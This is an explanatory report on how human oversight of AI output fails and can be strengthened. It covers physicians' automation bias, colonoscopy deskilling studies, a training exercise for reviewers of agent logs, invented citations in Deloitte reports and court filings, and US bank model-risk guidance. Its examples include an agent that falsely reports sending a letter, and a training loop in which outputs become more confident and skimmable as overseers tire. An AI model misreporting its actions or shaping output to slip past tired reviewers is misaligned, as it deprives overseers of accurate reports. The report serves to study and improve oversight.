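In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference sources, but didn't have to. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that half of them, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration on Veeva, *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

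| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 22 | 22 |
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the gaps on the three with wrong advice. If the errors affected only those three, first-choice accuracy on them fell from about 90% to about 62%, or nearly one extra wrong diagnosis per physician.

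Automation bias may not explain the whole difference in scores. The comparison group had correct advice on the same cases, so a physician who rejected the wrong advice but couldn't solve a hard case alone would also have scored lower. A third group working without the chatbot would have shown how much of the difference came from bad advice and how much from lacking good advice.

The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that physicians still make mistakes after 20 hours of training, but not how much the training helped. The trained physicians lost 14 points. Untrained physicians might have lost 28, which would mean the training halved the loss, or the same 14, which would mean it had no protective effect.

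Two related trials don't show whether AI training helps, because every physician in them had received it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested the effect of giving 60 physicians access to a chatbot. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, based on the average judgement of three different language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

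This tested a warning at the moment of decision, not training. The traffic light probably helped more than the benchmark figure, because an average accuracy doesn't show which cases are wrong, but the physicians saw both together, so their separate effects are unknown. The warning would also miss an error that all three models share, and show a green light.

Medical experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An employer that lets expertise fade may therefore lose more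 protection than a course on AI can restore, although none of these trials compared the two.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined how this rate changed at four Polish centres after they introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the live video. It recognises images but does not generate content, so the findings may not carry over to chatbots or agents.

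After the AI was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether it was on. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years. Their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) after it. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

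The detection rate was 25.3% with the AI on. A centre that compared only its days with and without AI would have concluded that the software raised detection by about three percentage points, although both rates were lower than before the software was introduced.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued that the extra work could have left doctors rushed or tired. He also doubted that anyone could lose a skill built over 27 years in three months.

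A sceptic interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) pointed to the patients' ages. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The workload objection is harder to dismiss because the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

The result also depends heavily on a few people. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which can happen because a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually good one. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind that matters most, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

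### Lost skill or relaxed attention

A Norwegian study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had an AI polyp detector, while they used it and after they gave it up. The measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

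| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the statistical range excludes a fall as large as the average in the Polish study, although the two studies' ranges overlap. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, but after allowing for which doctor did each examination, the researchers found no sign that these doctors had learned anything lasting from it. These doctors also gained nearly a year and a half of ordinary experience between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

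Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the conflicting results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If that is right, the Polish doctors had become used to help and looked less carefully without it, but they hadn't lost the ability to find adenomas. Deskilling would then be the wrong word, although their patients would have been no better off than if the doctors had lost the skill.

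The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI, yet their detection rate fell in those examinations. If the AI did cause the fall, regular practice without it isn't enough by itself to protect a skill. People may also need a reason to concentrate on the unaided cases, such as seeing their own detection rate for them.

Training may also have played a part. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the Polish researchers, told Michigan Public that doctors of his generation learned from books and teachers, and that "No one told us how to use AI." The Norwegian doctors had standard training on judging polyps and using the software before their study began. But the countries, software and measures also differed, so the comparison can't show that training made the difference.

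Direct evidence of deskilling remains scarce, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found it in only one study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

### The case that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer." When an agent does the work, its user less often looks for evidence, weighs alternatives and builds up knowledge. Reviewing the agent depends on those same habits. As they weaken, people fall back on shortcuts, such as taking fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and they lose track of what the agent is doing.

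Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If a tired overseer approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, and developers count that approval as success, training favours more such summaries, even if no developer intends it. The next overseer has even less reason to look closely.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. It comes from self-reports by software developers, studies of students, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The colonoscopy studies conflict, and they concern doctors doing a task with assistance rather than people supervising an agent. No one has followed overseers of agents for long enough to measure whether they get worse. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a risk, not as something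 they have observed.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that agents change faster than people can adjust. The second point seems stronger, because a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may have to start again with its successor. But the Norwegian results give the objection some support, since they suggest that harm from AI assistance need not last.

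Others think clearer explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and propose better interfaces themselves, but they point out that reading an explanation takes the same attention that long sessions use up, and that a wrong explanation can increase trust. Consistent with this, a better display of an agent's work in an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raised people's confidence without making them meaningfully more accurate. The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did help, though, possibly because it added an independent judgement of the chatbot's answer instead of more detail about how the chatbot had reached it.

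The most far-reaching objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at aligning AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes. They add that training on human ratings can't fix the problem if the raters have stopped paying attention. Better alignment would still mean fewer errors to catch, but operators get little practice at dealing with failure when a system rarely fails, as Bainbridge argued about industrial plants.

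### What to teach people who check agents

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, puts competence in ordinary endoscopy first. Doctors then learn the basics of machine learning, what performance figures mean and where a system is likely to fail, and practise with approved products. The curriculum covers both automation bias and algorithm aversion, so it addresses trusting AI too little as well as too much. It also tells clinics to monitor detection rates before, during and after the introduction of AI, which would reveal a fall like the one in Poland.

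At least 90% of the experts who voted agreed with each statement on training and AI knowledge. The society relied on expert opinion because prospective studies were lacking, but the experts' agreement is no substitute for evidence. The society made no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or first master the basics without it.

For agents, Mitchell and colleagues offer a longer list that combines training with changes to the job. They compiled it largely from earlier research and did not test it on people who oversee agents. These are the parts most relevant to training:

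| Measure | What staff do | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Regularly do the underlying task without AI | No test with agents; Polish detection fell despite frequent unaided work |
| Lessons on typical errors | Learn what goes wrong and how fluent output differs from correct output | Trained physicians still erred; no untrained group for comparison |
| Self-monitoring | Learn to notice when their attention is fading | No test with agents; programmers who missed defects usually felt confident |
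| Own view first | Record a judgement before seeing the AI's | Support from research on simpler decision aids, not agents |
| Seeded errors | Look for planted mistakes, then learn which they missed | Established for measuring; programmers improved after feedback, but without a comparison group |
| Breaks and rotation | Stop or change task before attention fails | Support from older research on attention; best timing for agent reviewers unknown |

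Recording your own view first is the easiest of these to add to daily work. For example, before opening the chatbot's answer, a physician writes down the most likely diagnosis and what finding would change their mind. They then read the advice and note whether they changed their answer. This makes it harder to drift towards the AI's view unnoticed, and it leaves a record of how the advice affected their answer.

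Suppose physicians are right in 70 of 100 cases before they see the AI's advice. After seeing it, they correct 15 of their 30 mistakes but abandon five correct diagnoses, which leaves them with 80 right. A hospital that compared only the two totals would see a gain of ten and miss the five patients whose diagnoses went from right to wrong. Those five cases are also the best teaching material, because they show which wrong advice persuades the hospital's own staff.

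Writing down a view takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. No one can predict every step of an agent's run, but a reviewer can list beforehand which records the agent should open, what it should change and what result would be surprising. The reviewer can then check the log against this list instead of just following its account of events.

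Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to choose reviewers who know the task, keep them independent of anyone who benefits from approval, and remove output targets that penalise careful checking. Even trained reviewers can't check carefully if their schedule allows only one minute per case.

### A half-day exercise

A hospital could combine several of these measures in one morning. Its agent might read the laboratory report after a colonoscopy, apply the hospital's rule for when the patient should return, book the appointment and write to the patient. Trainers would take logs from closed cases, remove personal details and plant errors in some of the logs.

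| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Decide three cases from the original documents, without AI |
| 9:30 | Lesson on typical errors, with a log extract for each |
| 10:15 | Break |
| 10:30 | Review 20 logs at four minutes each, eight of them with a planted error |
| 11:50 | Go through the missed errors and false alarms |
| 12:30 | End |

In one log, the agent opens the report of another patient with the same surname. In another, it applies last year's rule. In others, it ignores the second page of a report, or tells the patient's doctor that it sent a letter although the sending command failed. The hardest error is a correct appointment date that the agent took from the wrong record. Reviewers get credit only if they name the error and point to the line in the log that reveals it, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

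The score is the percentage of errors caught minus the percentage of sound cases rejected. Someone who catches six of the eight errors and rejects three of the 12 sound cases scores 75 minus 25, or 50. Approving everything scores 0, and rejecting everything without naming any errors scores minus 100. Eight errors are too few to rank individuals, because a person who catches six could have a true catch rate from 35% to 97%. A department's combined results are more reliable and show which kinds of error its reviewers tend to miss.

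The hospital could add the comparison that the Pakistani trial lacked by randomly picking half of the participants to have the lesson before the 20 logs and giving it to the others afterwards. Any difference in scores beyond chance would then be the effect of the lesson, and everyone would still have had it by the end of the morning. A second set of logs three months later would show whether the benefit lasts.

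The trainer should spend the full 40 minutes going through the results, because people may not draw the right lesson by themselves. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture, practice cases with a chatbot and a debriefing, but still didn't reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report a similar problem among physicians, who struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions. The trainer should therefore show each missed error beside the log line that contradicted the agent.

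The exercise measures how well reviewers find errors when they are looking for them, so a good score is weak evidence of how well they do on the job. In the exercise, 40% of the logs contain an error, while in daily work errors may be rare and the queue long. Adding a few deliberate errors to the normal queue, with a safeguard so that none reaches a patient, would show how well reviewers find errors under working conditions.

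### The risk of spying on reviewers

Employers can also look for warning signs in review data. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or disagreement that declines as the work gets more complex. They also propose two new checks: whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

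None of these signs proves that a reviewer has stopped paying attention, because reviewers also get faster as they learn and object less often when the agent improves.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being informative once people have a reason to aim for it. Staff rewarded for long reviews can leave a case open while they do something else, and staff rewarded for disagreement can reject a few harmless cases a day. Fear of a bad rating also gives reviewers a motive other than reducing risk, which undermines the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight.

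Mitchell and colleagues leave open how to balance these risks. A hospital could tell staff that it plants errors, report results by team and keep individual scores out of pay decisions. But the results shouldn't be completely anonymous, because a reviewer who repeatedly misses dangerous errors shouldn't keep approving cases alone. Staff and management could agree beforehand how many misses lead to retraining, who sees individual results and when the hospital deletes them.

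## Consultants and lawyers who signed off invented citations

Everyone on the Deloitte team that reviewed an Australian welfare system in 2025 had taken generative AI training that stressed checking output against the original sources. Their report still cited books and articles that don't exist. Deloitte's reviewers missed these errors, though looking up a title takes a few minutes and little skill. Checking an agent's code is harder, and even careful programmers can struggle to find a hidden defect in it.

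### The report for the employment department

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the IT system that automates welfare penalties, such as pausing someone's unemployment benefit. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

Deloitte proposed analysing the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT and described the risks and safeguards to DEWR, which assessed the proposal and consented. But the invented references came from a different use of AI. In a letter of September 2, 2025, released in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*, Deloitte said that just before delivery the team had also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform, MyAssist, for two "publishing related tasks": shortening the summary of a court case and helping to "complete and format citations". Unlike formatting, completing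 a citation means supplying missing details, and a language model may invent plausible ones.

The report appeared in July. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. On August 22 a journalist sent DEWR a list of errors. The list, which is among DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, included two nonexistent books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a nonexistent article attributed to Carolyn Adams and a real article by Terry Carney cited under the wrong title. Fortune (2025) also reported a fabricated quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

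Deloitte delivered a corrected version on September 26, and DEWR posted it on October 3, just before a long weekend in much of Australia. DEWR's web page mentions "a small number of corrections". RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) describes a rewritten reference list and more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes.

Deloitte was slow to disclose its use of AI. It told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause of the errors, but DEWR's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that Deloitte had never told her department that AI had caused them. She also noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. When Deloitte listed its corrections to the report, the only AI disclosure it mentioned adding was about the agreed analysis of code, which had not caused the false citations.

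Rishniw demanded the final instalment back, and Deloitte repaid the A$97,587, about 22% of the contract's value. The Department of Finance told a Senate hearing it had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The partner responsible for the report later left Deloitte, as HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* reported.

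Deloitte maintains that the corrections changed none of its findings, which may well be true of findings based on the code. But if removing more than a dozen references affected no finding, those references hadn't supported any.

### What each reviewer could have checked

In September, Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with company policies, correcting some errors and missing others. But in October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts can be true if someone read the output without opening the sources.

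Deloitte didn't explain in these letters who had reviewed the citations. A consulting report typically passes through the following stages, each of which offers a chance to notice an invented book:

| Reviewer | Usual focus | Check that would expose an invented book |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Wording and layout | Compare the AI's reference list with the list given to it |
| Manager | Argument and consistency | Look up the most frequently cited sources |
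| Partner | Conclusions and risk to the firm | Ask who opened each source, and see the record |
| Client | Usefulness of the recommendations | Search for a few titles in a library catalogue |

The author's check takes the least effort, because any title that appears only in the AI's version is suspect. The manager's check would also have worked here, since the report cited one of the invented Crawford books on five pages.

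However, each reviewer has a reason to leave the checking to someone else. The manager assumes that the author has read the sources, and the partner assumes that the manager would have noticed a problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, where each person feels less responsible because others are involved. The client is paying for expertise it lacks. Accounting Times calls accounting services a "credence good", one whose quality buyers can't easily judge.

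Adding reviewers can therefore make a report less reliable. One person who knows nobody else will check might look up half of the references, so an invented one has a 50% chance of getting through. If four people each look up only 10% because they rely on the others, an invented reference has a 66% chance of getting through, even if they choose which ones to check independently. If they all check the same few familiar sources, the chance rises to 90%.

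The references also looked convincing on a quick read. Crawford is a real scholar who has written a book on the rule of law and blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books. The Carney citation had the right author, journal, year and issue. Readers who know the field slightly may find such references more convincing than readers who don't know it at all, because they recognise the names. Rudge knew the field well enough to be suspicious, but anyone could have confirmed the problem by searching for the titles.

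### The duty of the lawyer who signs

Courts counter diffusion of responsibility by holding the person who signs a document accountable for it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the filing. Relying on a colleague or a chatbot doesn't remove that duty.

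In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a passenger's lawyers cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz did the research, and Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the decisions. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, but Schwartz and LoDuca initially stood by them. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000 and made them notify the judges falsely named as authors of the opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

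In *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison says he was naive to assume that the publicity would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake. In Lacey v. State Farm (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline, and lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, used that outline in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of 27 were wrong. The court's special master, Michael Wilner, found the cited decisions persuasive, or at least intriguing, until he tried to look them up. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

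Some judges have since gone beyond fines. In Johnson v. Dunn (2025), one lawyer added unverified citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft, and neither that colleague nor the head of their practice group checked them. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

Even a large firm with an AI policy can file invented citations. On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion contained several inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Nine days after the filing, partner Andrew Dietderich apologised to the judge. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan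 & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that he wrote that the firm had comprehensive AI policies and training, but the people preparing the motion had not followed the policies. PYMNTS, drawing on Reuters, adds that a second internal review also missed the errors. If the second reviewer assumed that the first had followed the policy, then effectively nobody checked the citations.

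Outsiders exposed the errors in all of these cases, but the public never hears about invented citations that a firm catches before filing.

### Why the number of known cases is not an error rate

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court cases involving AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. It contained 149 cases in early June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 1,545 a year later, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

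The count could have risen tenfold without lawyers becoming ten times more careless. It omits failures that nobody noticed, as do reports of agents deleting data, and the number of filings prepared with AI is unknown. Charlotin includes a case mainly when a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so the count could also have risen because opponents and judges became better at spotting fakes.

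The count is an even poorer measure of oversight inside law firms. Willison quotes an analysis for Stanford Law School in which Riana Pfefferkorn found that people representing themselves account for most of the US cases. These litigants have no manager or partner to check their work.

### Contract terms and disclosure

Australia's Department of Finance has added AI clauses to its templates for consulting contracts. The department's *FOI 25-26/174* summarises the terms, which let an agency forbid AI or consent to it. If the agency consents, the consultant may use only approved systems and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records of their use. The government also plans a clause that makes consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

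Under these terms, using an unapproved tool for DEWR's citations would clearly have breached the contract. The terms do less to ensure that someone checks the sources. Deloitte did review the AI's output in 2025, and another review in which nobody opened the sources could still satisfy a clause that requires only "quality assurance checks".

Disclosing AI use doesn't ensure proper checking either. Deloitte disclosed in a A$166,000 report for Western Australia that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. In October 2026 readers pointed out, first on Reddit, that the report cited nonexistent sources. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that Guardian Australia then found two costs in the appendix that added up to A$659 million, while the report gave A$399 million. Checking that total would have taken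 seconds, though Stanciuc doesn't attribute the error to AI.

The state government said it had been told the errors didn't affect the findings, but sought a refund. It later suspended Deloitte from government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026).

### Verification logs and automatic citation checks

With a verification log, a named person checks each reference by saving a link or copy of the source, copying out the passage that supports the claim, and signing the entry. Copying the passage matters because people can tick a box marked "verified" without opening the source. The partner then opens a random sample of the saved sources instead of trusting the signatures.

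Finding every cited source would cost little compared with the fee for a large report. If a report has 150 references and each takes three minutes to find, the work takes seven and a half hours. At A$300 an hour, that is A$2,250, or about 0.5% of the original DEWR contract. Reading enough of each source to confirm that it supports the claim might take another ten minutes per reference, or 25 more hours.

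Software can do much of the first part. An automatic checker extracts each citation, searches for it in a database, and reports missing sources or details that don't match. Charlotin offers one called Pelaikan, which is free for three documents a month. A firm can test such a tool, or its own staff, by seeding documents with invented references and removing them before delivery.

Courts can also require lawyers to verify their citations explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The rule makes clear what lawyers must check, but someone who signs a brief without reading it can also sign the verification without checking the citations.

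A tool that searches real legal documents before answering reduces the risk of invented citations but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. These errors can include citing a real case that doesn't support the claim, which checking that the case exists won't catch.

The Carney citation shows why someone still has to read the source. A checker could have flagged the wrong title and suggested the right one, leaving the reference details correct. But Deloitte had used the article to justify design principles for the software, whereas the journalist's email to DEWR described it as an argument against "excessive restricted conditionality" in welfare.

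## How US banks govern their models

Large US banks have one group build a model and a separate group review it. The reviewers gain nothing from the model's approval, and they look for reasons to reject it. At consulting firms, by contrast, reviewers usually belong to the team that wants the report delivered.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described this system in April 2011 in a joint letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the letter in 2017. Banks therefore have long experience with model governance, but in April 2026 the three agencies replaced the letter with guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents, which banks are now adding.

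### The 2011 guidance

SR 11-7 defined a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A mortgage model, for example, might use an applicant's income, debts and house price to estimate a 2% chance of default. The bank uses this figure to decide whether to lend and at what rate.

Model risk is the danger of harm from decisions based on a model's output. A mortgage model may be wrong because its developers fitted it to years in which house prices only rose. But an accurate model can do as much damage if a manager applies it to business loans. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that underestimated how often losses would occur together in a severe downturn.

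Every model goes into an inventory that records its purpose, owner and known limits. Validators then test it, normally before the bank uses it. They check whether the theory and data behind it make sense (conceptual soundness), whether it keeps working as customers and markets change (ongoing monitoring), and whether its estimates match what happens (outcomes analysis). If a mortgage model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 310 defaulted, the validators have to find out whether the economy worsened or the model was wrong from the start.

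The central idea is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. SR 11-7 made it depend on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on new loans has the wrong incentives, one who doesn't understand the statistics lacks competence, and one whom the lending department can ignore lacks influence. These three requirements closely match three of the conditions Sterz and colleagues later set for individual overseers: fitting intentions, epistemic access and causal power. But a validator can spend weeks on one model, so approval fatigue is less of a danger than it is for someone who answers an agent's prompts all day.

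SR 11-7 divided the work roughly like this:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Board and senior management | Set the policy on model risk and receive reports on it |
| Model owner, usually in a business unit | Use the model only for its approved purpose and report problems |
| Validator | Test the model, demand changes and, if necessary, restrict its use |
| Internal audit | Check whether the others did their jobs, without repeating the validation |

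### What changed in April 2026

The new guidance is called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. It keeps the inventory, validation, effective challenge and monitoring, but it is looser in several respects:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Only complex ones, without simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules |
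| Size of bank | No threshold in the original | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use require |
| Board of directors | Responsible for the whole framework | Not mentioned |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the revision as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. The effort a bank puts into a model should now depend on the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much business relies on the output) with purpose. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. For immaterial models, listing them and watching for changes may be enough.

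Sorting models by importance can save a bank a great deal of validation work. A bank with 1,000 models, each taking one specialist six weeks to validate fully, would need about 130 people to validate them all every year. Validating only the 150 most important would take about 20 people. The approach depends on sorting the models correctly, because a dangerous model in the bottom group gets hardly any scrutiny.

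The OCC (2025) had already told community banks that they didn't have to validate their models every year. The new guidance can also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it uses many models or unusually complex ones.

Banks also face less risk of criticism from examiners. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance. A footnote adds that regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices", the legal standard for conduct that endangers a bank. SR 11-7 was officially guidance too, but according to the opinion piece in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations.

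Under the new text, the quality of validation also depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's organisation chart. This is sensible, because a separate department can still approve everything it sees. But rigour takes longer to check, because examiners have to read the validators' work. They can confirm in minutes that validators don't report to the developers.

### The systems left out

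A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the next sentence in the Federal Reserve text, each bank's own "risk management and governance practices should guide" its choice of controls for anything the document doesn't cover, including these systems.

Banks often combine systems that the guidance covers with systems that it doesn't. A bank may look for money laundering with a statistical model, which is covered, and fixed rules, which aren't, then have an AI agent, also excluded, write up the results. Excluded systems can also affect covered ones. If a chatbot summarises borrowers' files and the summaries feed a credit model, the chatbot's mistakes become bad inputs, and input quality is part of the credit model's risk. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another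 opinion piece, points out that auditors already trace such chains from generative tools to the reserves that banks hold against bad loans.

In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to publish a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative AI and agents. They don't appear to have published it by early December 2026, more than seven months later.

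In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

The federal equivalent followed on November 4, when the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", in line with a recent executive order. The framework has 16 components, from permitted use to internal audit, and applies mainly to generative AI and agents. It creates no expectations for banks, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence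 Use* (2026), they aren't expected to use it to assess themselves either. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The note is evidence that someone checked the text, but it doesn't show whether the check found anything.

### An agent that drafts suspicious activity reports

US banks must report suspected criminal transactions to the Treasury, usually within 30 days of detecting them. Each report contains a narrative explaining who did what and why it looks suspicious. Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets files 3,000 reports a year. Software flags unusual transactions, and an investigator decides which to report. An agent running on an outside company's language model then collects the account records and drafts the narrative. The investigator corrects the draft and files the report.

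**Inventory.** The traditional entry works for much of this, since the agent has an owner, a purpose and known limits. What is less clear is what the entry should describe:

| Entry | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | A vendor update that affects every tool using the model | The difference between drafting a crime report and drafting a newsletter |
| The use | The legal duties and the consequences of a mistake | Changes to the model or tools underneath |
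| The agent, with its instructions, data and tools | What the system is able to do | Errors that arrive from other agents |

The difficulty arises because a language model, unlike a mortgage model, can do many jobs. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of such systems. The most practical solution is probably to make each use the main entry and link it to the current versions of the agent and the language model. The owner then knows what the system is for, and the bank can trace a vendor update to every use it affects. The OCC's framework is compatible with this. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may record what an agent is and isn't designed to do, who may start it, which data it can reach and when a person must review or suspend it.

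Chains of agents need an owner as well. If another agent summarises the flagged transactions and leaves out a payment, the drafting agent's account can be incomplete even if it makes no mistakes of its own. The critical piece in American Banker argues that SR 11-7's named roles assumed individual models and that errors have no clear boundary in a network of agents. That describes the problem fairly, but established model risk management can still help. SR 26-2 tells banks to assess risk in aggregate, including how models depend on each other, and the same reasoning applies to agents.

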